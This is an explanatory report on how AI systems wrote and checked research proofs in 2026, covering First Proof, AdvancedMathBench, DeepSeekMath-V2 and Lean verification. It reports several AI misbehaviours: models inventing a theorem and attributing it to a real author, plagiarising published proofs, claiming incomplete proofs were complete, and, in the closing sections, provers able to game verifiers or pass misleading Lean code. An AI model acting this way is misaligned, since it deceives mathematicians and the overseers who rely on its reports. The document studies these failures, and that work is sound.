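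ProofCouncil's solution gave the counterexamples and proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6, which adds values such as 2/7 and 2/9. All three referees judged the mathematics correct and new but asked for minor revisions. They noted that citations were missing and that the system had not recognised its main tool as an instance of the conjecture in another form. Recognising this could have led the system to the 10⁻⁴⁶ result as well.

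The referees rejected the solutions from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the UCLA harness and Momus. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution covered the whole range from 0 to 1/3, but its proof relied on two lemmas that were not in the sources it cited. A slightly weakened version of one lemma would imply a form of another open conjecture. The UCLA harness relied on a similar pair of lemmas, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to one of them. Momus proved the case p = 1/k using a published argument without crediting it, then wrongly claimed that no other positive value works.

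ChatGPT's solution would have passed a final-answer test whose answer key was the range that Milojević and Sudakov suspect is correct, and ProofCouncil's would have failed. The referees instead passed ProofCouncil's solution, which claimed less but proved what it claimed. A pass on this problem does not mean a complete solution, because the human proof also leaves most of the range from 0 to 1/3 open.

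### Meticulous on easy steps, vague on hard ones

ChatGPT's unsupported lemmas are typical. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues report that solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and skim over the hardest ones. One proof that passed, for example, justified an identity of the kind (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" at the crucial point, and others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

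The most blatant case was ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT invented a theorem, attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author, and deduced the result from it in a few lines. The invented theorem was essentially the statement to be proved.

The flaw in its solution to Problem 5, on a heat equation with random noise, was much harder to find. The solution used a published result as if it applied at every starting point, when it applies only at almost every one. Closing that gap was the difficulty of the problem, and the step was labelled the "key point" in the solution. The referees wrote in their summary that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. On the same problem, ProofCouncil produced a proof that all three referees rated essentially flawless. It used a different approach from the human proof,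 which took three mathematicians four to five weeks, and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

More than half of the 39 solutions had missing or incorrect citations. For Problem 2, Richard Schwartz reformulated his recent theorem on paper Möbius bands so that nobody could simply quote it. Three systems solved the problem by adapting his published proof. Some of their solutions followed his paper line by line, down to its labels for points, without crediting him for the argument. A journal would probably have rejected them for plagiarism, but they passed under the June rules because the mathematics was right.

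Valid proofs could also be poor explanations. The referees of Problem 6 found ChatGPT's proof complete and correct, but one described it as the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

The USAMO judges had been troubled that models always claimed success, and the June results were a little better in this respect. In five of the 22 failed solutions, according to the published summaries, the system admitted in some way that its proof was incomplete. Three of the five were from Momus, although one of those was written largely as if it were complete. None came from ChatGPT on its own, but its prompt had told it not to return until it had a complete proof, which does little to encourage such admissions.

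### October: separate marks and a penalty for wrong answers

A correct proof could receive the same June grade whether it was well written, almost unreadable or copied. For the third batch, 30 reviewers gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). The organisers also raised the page limit for the human proofs to 12.

They also introduced negative marks, so that a wrong answer would score worse than no answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, explain that scores ran from −1 to 1, an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct, and declining to answer scored zero. If every right answer earned 1 and every wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's expected score only when the proof was more likely right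 than wrong.

The table gives the results of both refereed batches. Anthropic provided the Siege harness. An academic team built MerLean, and Humanize runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

| System | Main model | Correct (of 10) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June** | | | |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
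| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| **October** | | | |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

At least one system solved each of the October problems. On two of them, "rhizomic topology" and "hyperfield cubes", four of the five systems got full marks for correctness. Only ProofCouncil solved two others, "flow entropy" and "Tyurin mirrors". It failed only on "geodesic boundaries", which GPT-6 Astra solved with a score of 0.67.

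Siege declined five problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. Negative marks are meant to encourage systems to hold back answers in this way, but the result is weak evidence that Siege could tell its good proofs from its bad ones, because two of the submitted proofs fell short and nobody knows how many of the withheld answers were wrong.

Every proof from Humanize contained major errors. First Proof (2026) reports that the reviewers judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. This suggests a lag of at least ten months, compared with the lag of about four months that Epoch AI measured on general benchmarks in May.

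Citations were much better in October than in June but still lagged behind correctness. Reviewers found them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. In June, the referees flagged citation problems in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions and six of ProofCouncil's nine. Exposition was still generally weak. A third of ProofCouncil's October solutions had a negative average score for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct.

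### How ProofCouncil drafts, criticises and revises

ProofCouncil gives one model the role of author and another the role of critic. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the June version, in which GPT-5.5 Pro filled both roles. The author writes a proof in one file and keeps ideas and failed attempts in another. The critic reads the files and lists errors and gaps, and the author revises.

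The author can also put a question to a "council" of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which answer without seeing one another's replies. It can also have a separate model run calculations in mathematical software, and in several cases these calculations turned up counterexamples to claims in a draft.

The critic normally has the record of earlier rounds so it can follow up on its objections. The harness wipes that record every three rounds, because a critic that has followed a proof through many drafts may no longer read it independently. When a critic with a record accepts a proof, a fresh critic reads it too. The process ends early only if the fresh critic also accepts the proof and the author has marked it as ready. Otherwise it continues until it reaches a limit on rounds, money or time.

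Problem 10 shows the value of the second reading. The critic with a record accepted seven intermediate versions, but the fresh critic rejected all seven. The referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. Jiang and colleagues found something similar in Ansatz, a later harness from UCLA. When the models that proposed intermediate claims also reviewed them, they rejected 3 of 831. A separate verifier then reread 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. The gap is large, although the 206 were not a random sample and the verifier was itself a model.

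A fresh critic can still accept a flawed proof or reject a sound one. On Problem 8, it accepted a proof whose central assertion was not in the works cited for it. Schmitt and colleagues later gave that proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, which partly identified the weak point but still recommended only minor revisions. After being given the human proof, it recommended major revisions instead. On Problem 3, the critic rejected every version, including the one the referees passed. ProofCouncil would have failed that problem if it had submitted only what its critic approved.

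#### Checking, or just more computing?

ProofCouncil produced solutions to nine of the June problems and passed six. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone passed four of the same nine. The harness cost about thirty times as much as the model alone, or roughly $1,500 for each additional problem solved. In October the harness again led by two problems, at about $930 for each additional one.

Such a lead evidently depends heavily on how a harness uses its extra calls, not just on how much it spends on computing. The UCLA harness used the same main model in June and cost 41 times as much as the model alone, but passed the same five problems. MerLean, which had GPT-6 Astra as one of its two models, solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra on its own.

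Checking is less clearly the reason for ProofCouncil's lead. It gained two problems in June, Problems 3 and 5, and Schmitt and colleagues report that the council contributed useful ideas on both. The critic's verdict on Problem 3 was wrong throughout, though its objections may still have improved the drafts. In October ProofCouncil also had access to a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra, which the single-model entry did not use.

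ProofCouncil's lead could be luck. ProofCouncil and the single model got different results on six problems across the two batches, excluding the June problem that ProofCouncil lost to technical errors. ProofCouncil did better on five of the six and the single model did better on one. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

A better test would give the single model the same budget. ProofCouncil's $1,888 would have paid for about 52 runs of GPT-6 Astra on the whole October set. But a person or a program would then have to choose the best of the 52 proofs for each problem, so even this comparison would not fully separate the effect of more computation from the effect of checking.

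### Short problems, public systems and scarce referees

The choice of problems affects the scores in both directions. The limit on proof length makes the test easier than research as a whole, because it excludes most of the long arguments that take mathematicians years. Problem 7 had taken its authors only a few hours. But in June the organisers also looked for problems that needed an unusual idea and that public models could not solve in half an hour, which made the set harder than a random sample of short lemmas. Williams told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the unsolved June problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. A score of six out of ten therefore does not estimate the share of research problems that a system could solve. Each problem also came with a precise question, and finding good questions is a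 large part of research.

The scores also do not measure the best that AI could do at the time, because only public systems were allowed. This excluded Google's Aletheia, which is designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The rule makes sense because it lets mathematicians know what they could get for their own money and lets others inspect the prompts and the code.

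The referees rarely disagreed about whether a solution should pass. Jiang and colleagues list all the June recommendations, in which the referees gave different grades to roughly a fifth of the solutions but disagreed about passing in only one of the 39 cases. The referees could ask one another mathematical questions, so their judgements were not fully independent.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls First Proof an independent assessment, although Anthropic and OpenAI have donated to it and both had systems in the October test. The donations came without conditions. In June they helped pay for creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for the referees, and none of the money went to the editors. Anonymous grading limits the scope for favouritism, and the organisers publish the proofs, referee reports and logs, so outsiders can check the verdicts.

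Such checking takes a lot of expert time. The 39 June solutions required about a hundred referee reports. At that rate, the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October would need about 1,800. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings in June was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Developers can avoid this work by having a model check the proofs, as Jiang and colleagues did when they ran Ansatz on both refereed batches. Ansatz's own verifier accepted full solutions to nine of the ten problems in each batch, but its verdicts are not comparable with the referees'.

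## AdvancedMathBench: models as checkers of proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested eleven models on writing proofs and judging them, and found that a model's skill at writing proofs was a poor predictor of its skill at judging them. People who use models to check proofs usually assume that checking a proof is easier than finding one. A student can follow in an afternoon an argument that took years to discover, so a model too weak to find a proof might still judge it reliably.

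### When checking is easier than finding

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a precise version of the assumption. Finding a factor of 8,051 may take some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. The two factors are a certificate, a short piece of evidence for a "yes" answer that a fixed procedure can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Problems whose "yes" answers all have such certificates form the class NP. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

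A formal proof is close to a certificate in this sense. Lean applies the same rules to every proof, which takes no mathematical insight.

A prose proof is different because it leaves out steps that the reader has to supply. Proving a missing step can be as hard as solving the original problem. In the First Proof test of June 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the heat-equation problem skipped the step that made the problem difficult. The checker is also different, because a model may give different verdicts on the same proof each time it reads it, and it is not guaranteed to reject every invalid proof.

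Once somebody points to a mistake in a proof, others can often confirm it quickly by rereading the step or testing a counterexample. A report that finds no mistakes doesn't establish that the proof is correct, because a careless reader could have written the same report.

### 245 problems and 888 proofs

The benchmark has two parts. In the first, models write proofs for 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 from doctoral qualifying exams. The listing of *AdvancedMathBench* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives the number of problems as 296. In the second part, models say whether each of 888 proofs is valid and give reasons. Other models wrote these proofs, and human experts had already marked them.

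One of the proofs concerns the classical fact that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. An argument for this may show that a shortest curve, if one exists, must be a circle, without showing that a shortest curve exists. This gap is easy to miss, and it leaves the theorem unproved even if every line of the argument is correct.

AdvancedMathBench measures how well a model judges proofs by balanced F1. This is the harmonic mean, 2ar/(a + r), of the share of valid proofs the judge accepts (a) and the share of invalid proofs it rejects (r). A judge that accepts every proof or rejects every proof scores zero, because one of the two shares is zero. A judge that tosses a coin scores about 50%.

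The best scores were 65.1% on a strict version of the test, which requires a model's reasons to be sound as well as its verdict, and 76.0% on verdicts alone. All eleven models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so both figures reflect the models available in the middle of that year.

The researchers also compared how well models write proofs with how well they judge them, using the same 31 doctoral-level problems and 91 proofs of them. The table shows results for seven of the eleven models under the strict rules.

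| Model | Problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 62% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 99% | 41% | 58% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% | 68% |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 22% | 96% | 34% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% | 49% |

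GPT-5.5 proved the most problems but rejected almost half of the valid proofs, while GLM-5.2, a much weaker prover, best balanced accepting valid proofs with rejecting invalid ones. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between proving and balanced F1 was only 0.21. Better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (a correlation of 0.78) but also tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). Strictness may explain some of this pattern, since a stricter judge rejects more proofs of both kinds. With so few models, only the 0.78 correlation would be unlikely to arise by chance.

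GPT-5.5's mistakes on the full set of 888 fit that reading. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict, treating a customary omission or an odd choice of notation as a real error. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. Intern-S2-Preview was more lenient, rejecting only 17 valid proofs and accepting 251 invalid ones.

Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors, such as circular arguments, false claims and unjustified leaps. Another 25 had structural errors, such as failing to reach the full conclusion. The paper infers that models struggle to detect flaws that are visible only in the argument as a whole. This is plausible, but the counts do not establish it, because such errors may have been the most common kind among all the invalid proofs.

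Structural errors accounted for only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures as a prover, yet it overlooked 25 structural errors as a judge. Evidently, a model that rarely makes a certain kind of mistake can still miss it in others' work.

#### A model graded the provers as well

The researchers trained a verifier, starting from Intern-S2-Preview, to mark new proofs of the 245 problems instead of having experts mark every one. On 94 expert-marked proofs kept out of its training, the verifier accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% and rejected 80.0%, respectively. The trained verifier had an advantage because it had learned from proofs in the same collection.

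By this verifier's count, GPT-5.5 proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones, the highest of any model. If the verifier made errors on those proofs at the rates just given, the true figures would be about 77% and 53%, because it would have rejected more valid proofs than it accepted invalid ones. This correction is rough because the error rates come from 94 proofs, but it gives an idea of how far a model's grading can shift a reported score.

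### How far to trust a pass

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of invalid proofs that it passes as valid. If a verifier passes 90% of valid proofs and 30% of invalid ones, then from 100 proofs of which 50 are valid, it passes 45 valid and 15 invalid proofs, so 75% of the proofs it passes are valid. If only 10 of the 100 are valid, it passes 9 valid and 27 invalid proofs, so only 25% of the proofs it passes are valid.

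In general, if a share p of the proofs is valid, and the verifier passes a share a of the valid proofs and a share f of the invalid ones, then the share of passed proofs that are valid is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

A pass multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by a/f. In this example a/f is three, so even odds become 3 to 1 and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3. On the 94 held-out proofs, a pass from GPT-5.5 also multiplied the odds by about three, and a pass from the trained verifier multiplied them by about five.

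Having the verifier read a proof again helps much less than it would if its errors on each reading were independent. With independent errors, passing a second reading would triple the odds again, and a proof that started at 1 to 9 would reach even odds. The trained verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Before the researchers added this rule, the verifier accepted 23% of the invalid proofs. If its errors were independent, an invalid proof would pass all eight readings less than once in 100,000 times, but 15% of them did. Most of the flawed proofs that passed one reading therefore passed all eight.

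Using different models as judges may help. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) used several to evaluate answers to 82 unsolved research questions, but warns that evaluators may share errors and that their agreement does not show how often they are wrong.

#### Choosing the best of many attempts

Many systems write many proofs and submit the one that a verifier rates highest. This works well when a fair share of the attempts are valid, as they were for o4-mini in the Open Proof Corpus, but badly on problems that the system cannot solve. If a verifier accepts 30% of invalid proofs and the attempts are independent, there is a 97% chance that it will accept at least one of ten invalid attempts. Even if it accepts only 1%, there is a 63% chance that it will accept at least one of a hundred.

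The winner in such a case is the attempt whose flaw this particular verifier was least able to detect, so it is not a typical failure. More attempts make it more likely that one has a flaw the verifier misses, and a more capable prover may unintentionally produce flaws that are harder to detect.

Training can do the same thing. When developers reward a prover with a verifier's score, they reinforce whatever the verifier rates highly, including errors it misses. A developer who wants to train on proofs instead of final answers has to deal with this problem unless they can pay experts to read millions of proofs.

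### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding a prover for judging itself accurately

The Chinese company DeepSeek addressed this problem in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe that models trained on final answers often declare a proof valid even when it contains obvious flaws, as the graders in "Proof or Bluff?" did. They set out to train a better judge of proofs and then use it to train a model that writes them.

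The researchers first collected 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and similar contests. One of DeepSeek's models wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to predict these scores. It received the problem and the proof but no reference solution, listed any faults and gave a score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' score and s′ was the verifier's.

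#### Checking the criticisms

A verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 earns the full reward even if the faults it lists do not exist. A prover that tried to fix those faults would learn nothing useful, and a person who read the criticism would be misled.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the criticisms too, and trained a second model to do the same. This "meta-verifier" reads the proof and the criticism, and judges whether the faults are real and whether they justify the verifier's score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier was no longer rewarded for a correct score with invented reasons. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. However, the meta-verifier itself measured that rise, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it.

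The method relies on the difference between finding a fault in a proof and checking a fault that has already been pointed out. Shao and colleagues report that checking is easier, and that models learn it from fewer examples.

#### Rewarding the prover

At first the prover's reward was the verifier's score for its proof. But when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, the prover tended to label it correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then had the prover add a self-assessment to each proof, in the verifier's format. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. The reward for the self-assessment depended on how close the prover's own score came to the verifier's and how highly the meta-verifier rated the reasons given for it.

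The table gives the total reward when the reasons get full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that cannot solve a problem now does better to say so than to present a flawed proof as correct. It does better still to find and fix the error before submitting, which is what Shao and colleagues wanted.

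The scheme rewards the prover for agreeing with the verifier, though, and the verifier can be wrong. If the verifier misses an error in a proof, the prover gets 1.00 for calling the proof correct. It gets less for honestly pointing out the error, at most 0.88 if it scores itself 0.5 and 0.76 if it scores itself 0.

#### Keeping the verifier ahead

As the prover improves, its remaining errors become subtler, so the verifier has to improve too. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof several times and had the meta-verifier review every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults in any of the analyses, the proof counted as correct. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking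 entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

If the verifier misses an error on every reading, the flawed proof becomes a training example of a valid one, so the procedure can reinforce the verifier's tendency to miss such errors. The experts' spot checks give some protection, depending on how many proofs they read and how carefully.

#### Results and what followed

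For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It kept the best proofs, revised them using the criticisms, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

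Human experts marked these final proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier. But DeepSeek chose the experts, and all three contests took place before it released the model, so solutions could have leaked. When the model fully solved a problem, its proof passed all 64 analyses. On the other problems, it typically identified the real faults in its own work, which is the most telling result about its ability to check proofs. The USAMO judges had found this ability missing eight months earlier. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the model identified its faults, and only a handful of problems were unsolved.

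They also tested the model on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 olympiad, letting it revise each proof up to seven times. Scores rose with the number of revisions, and the proofs the model rated highest scored better than its average proof. DeepSeek's own verifier graded this test, and the prover had been trained to get high scores from that verifier, so the gains are weaker evidence than the contest results.

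Other groups have since trained similar verifiers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-RM*, built one to provide rewards for whole proofs, using training data that needed little human effort. *AdvancedMathBench* tested whether it helps to reward good reasons. A verifier rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs among the 94, and one rewarded for its reasons as well rejected 72.1%, while both accepted about the same share of the valid ones. The difference is only a few proofs, but it is in the direction Shao and colleagues would expect. Adding more expert-marked examples, first of hard invalid proofs and then of valid ones, produced a larger gain.

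### Errors that models found in people's work

Some of the most striking evidence for models as checkers in 2026 came from mistakes in human work, although much of it is about solving problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and software tools, gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3.

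GPT-6 Astra's score at first looked lower because Chandra and colleagues had marked several of its answers wrong for differing from the experts' own. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, GPT-6 Astra's answer was right in every case.

GPT-6 Astra did the calculations afresh without reading the experts' solutions, and people found the mistakes after seeing that the answers differed. This is an old and reliable way to catch errors, because two calculations that disagree cannot both be right. But it requires a definite answer to compare, which most proofs don't have, and a checker able to solve the problem. It also doesn't show that a model can read an argument and locate the faulty step. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly dismissed two of the problems as impossible to solve.

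*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of older physics tests, found the same thing on a larger scale. It examined 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, on which the grader had rejected a model's answers. It traced 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. By late 2026, there was good reason to check an answer key when a leading model's answer differed from it.

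*To Err Is Human* (2025) is closer to actual checking. It describes a model-based checker that looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers from leading venues. The checker found some that could affect how readers interpret the results, and proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified.

#### The Masullo draft

The best-known case concerns a proof written entirely by a person. On 20 November 2026 Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for about twelve years. It proposed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months and that it was "so far looking good". They had planned to spend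 a year polishing it, but Vakil released it at once because an AI-assisted proof of the same result was announced that day.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models, in an update quoted in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). According to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on a summary by the mathematician John Baez, one key calculation may be wrong and one inference does not hold. The part that should derive the final result contained only placeholder text, and the main theorem was neither stated nor proved. Masullo said the draft had been unfit to circulate and he knew it contained many errors. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision.

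Few people could have read 940 pages of advanced number theory in eight hours, so the speed is impressive. But the task also favoured models. The draft was unfinished, anyone could see the placeholder, and finding one real fault among many was enough to show that the proof was incomplete. Nobody has published how many false alarms the models raised, or how much the mathematicians using them did to sort the real faults from the rest. GPT-5.5 tends to treat harmless omissions as errors, which suggests that such sorting takes work.

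The mathematicians could check each reported fault themselves, so they did not have to trust the models. If the models had found none, there would have been nothing to check, and the draft would still have needed expert readers or a formal proof.

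## OpenAI's October 2026 theorems: what a computer check establishes

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, many with a formal proof in Lean. A careful Lean check leaves very little doubt that the theorem in the code is true. It does not show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct, or even that the paper and the code prove the same theorem.

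### The release

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The 722 papers in the release fall into 372 groups. Each of the 372 results either resolves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6% of them.

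Some of those problems were famous. A 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and nobody had previously excluded them from a strip of any fixed width. Another paper proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof takes 62 pages and relies on two other results from the same release.

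Such dependence lets errors spread. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two other papers used. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October and repaired 14 others within a few days. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that Lean kept errors out of the rest, because all three withdrawals resulted from a single error.

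Estimates of how much of the release has Lean code vary. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, puts it at around 45% of the papers. On 10 October Leech and colleagues put the share with complete Lean proofs at 42%, and *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, says about a third. OpenAI had promised to add code over time, and some of the code is partial, so the estimates may differ because people counted different things on different dates.

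### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and the statement it proves is the code's type, which is roughly a label for the kind of thing the code is. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If the function is given a proof of something else, Lean reports an error, much as other programming languages do when a program tries to multiply a number by a word. Long proofs consist of many such steps, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks all of them.

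People and models seldom write out these steps. Instead, they use tactics, which are commands that generate the steps. One tactic, for example, proves identities such as (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1. An accidental mistake in a tactic won't get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel still checks the steps the tactic generates.

A proof can also use anything in the Mathlib library, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. These figures come from *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog by Thomas Hales (2026), who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres.

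Until recently, people had to translate proofs into formal code by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work. Autoformalisation, in which an AI system does the translation, became practical in 2026. In September Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its agents had written 13 million lines of code in 11 days. Quanta Magazine reports that by November the agents could do the same in 30 hours.

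### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard lists four questions to ask before accepting that a theorem is correct because an AI system's proof "was checked in Lean":

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

In mid-November he wrote that nobody had yet answered all of them for many of OpenAI's papers. He had no reason to think any would fail.

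#### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. It compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. The same mistake would be more dangerous in a conjecture that a model was free to prove or disprove. The model could "disprove" the conjecture by setting everything to zero, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof of the wrong statement.

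A statement can also be too easy to prove. If its conditions contradict one another, no case satisfies them all, so any conclusion follows. On the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) mentioned inconsistent assumptions placed just before a theorem as one simple way for an AI proof to look believable when it is not. Ravi and colleagues describe misstated problems and missing conditions as well-known faults in formal benchmarks too.

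How hard a statement is to check depends mostly on how many of its definitions are already in Mathlib. The theorem about zeros with real part above 7/8 takes nine lines to state and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of new code before anyone can state it in Lean.

The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in November, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. An AI system wrote them, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the theorem has been proved. This makes sense because the theorem lists every finite simple group, and a mistake in defining one of them would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable. But a mistake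 that made the theorem weaker would leave it provable.

Some of OpenAI's Lean code does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies, so the presence of code does not show that the theorem has been proved in Lean. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and in about 38 cases, roughly one in eight, the main theorem is missing from the code. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in its own right. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalisations were complete.

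#### Does the code compile?

Compiling the code means running Lean on all of it, which can be hard when there is a lot of code. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. He put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because code from an AI system could in theory delete his files. His machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

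#### Does it prove that statement?

Code can compile without proving its main theorem. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, but The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the ticks appear even if an earlier result it depends on contains a "sorry". An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A simple command lists every axiom behind a theorem, and any "sorry" also appears in the list. A legitimate, complete proof normally uses at most three standard axioms.

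The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This is a sensible precaution even if the model doesn't intend to deceive, because a developer who rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its code also rewards any misleading code that Lean accepts. Similarly, when the verifier is a model, provers are rewarded for errors the verifier misses.

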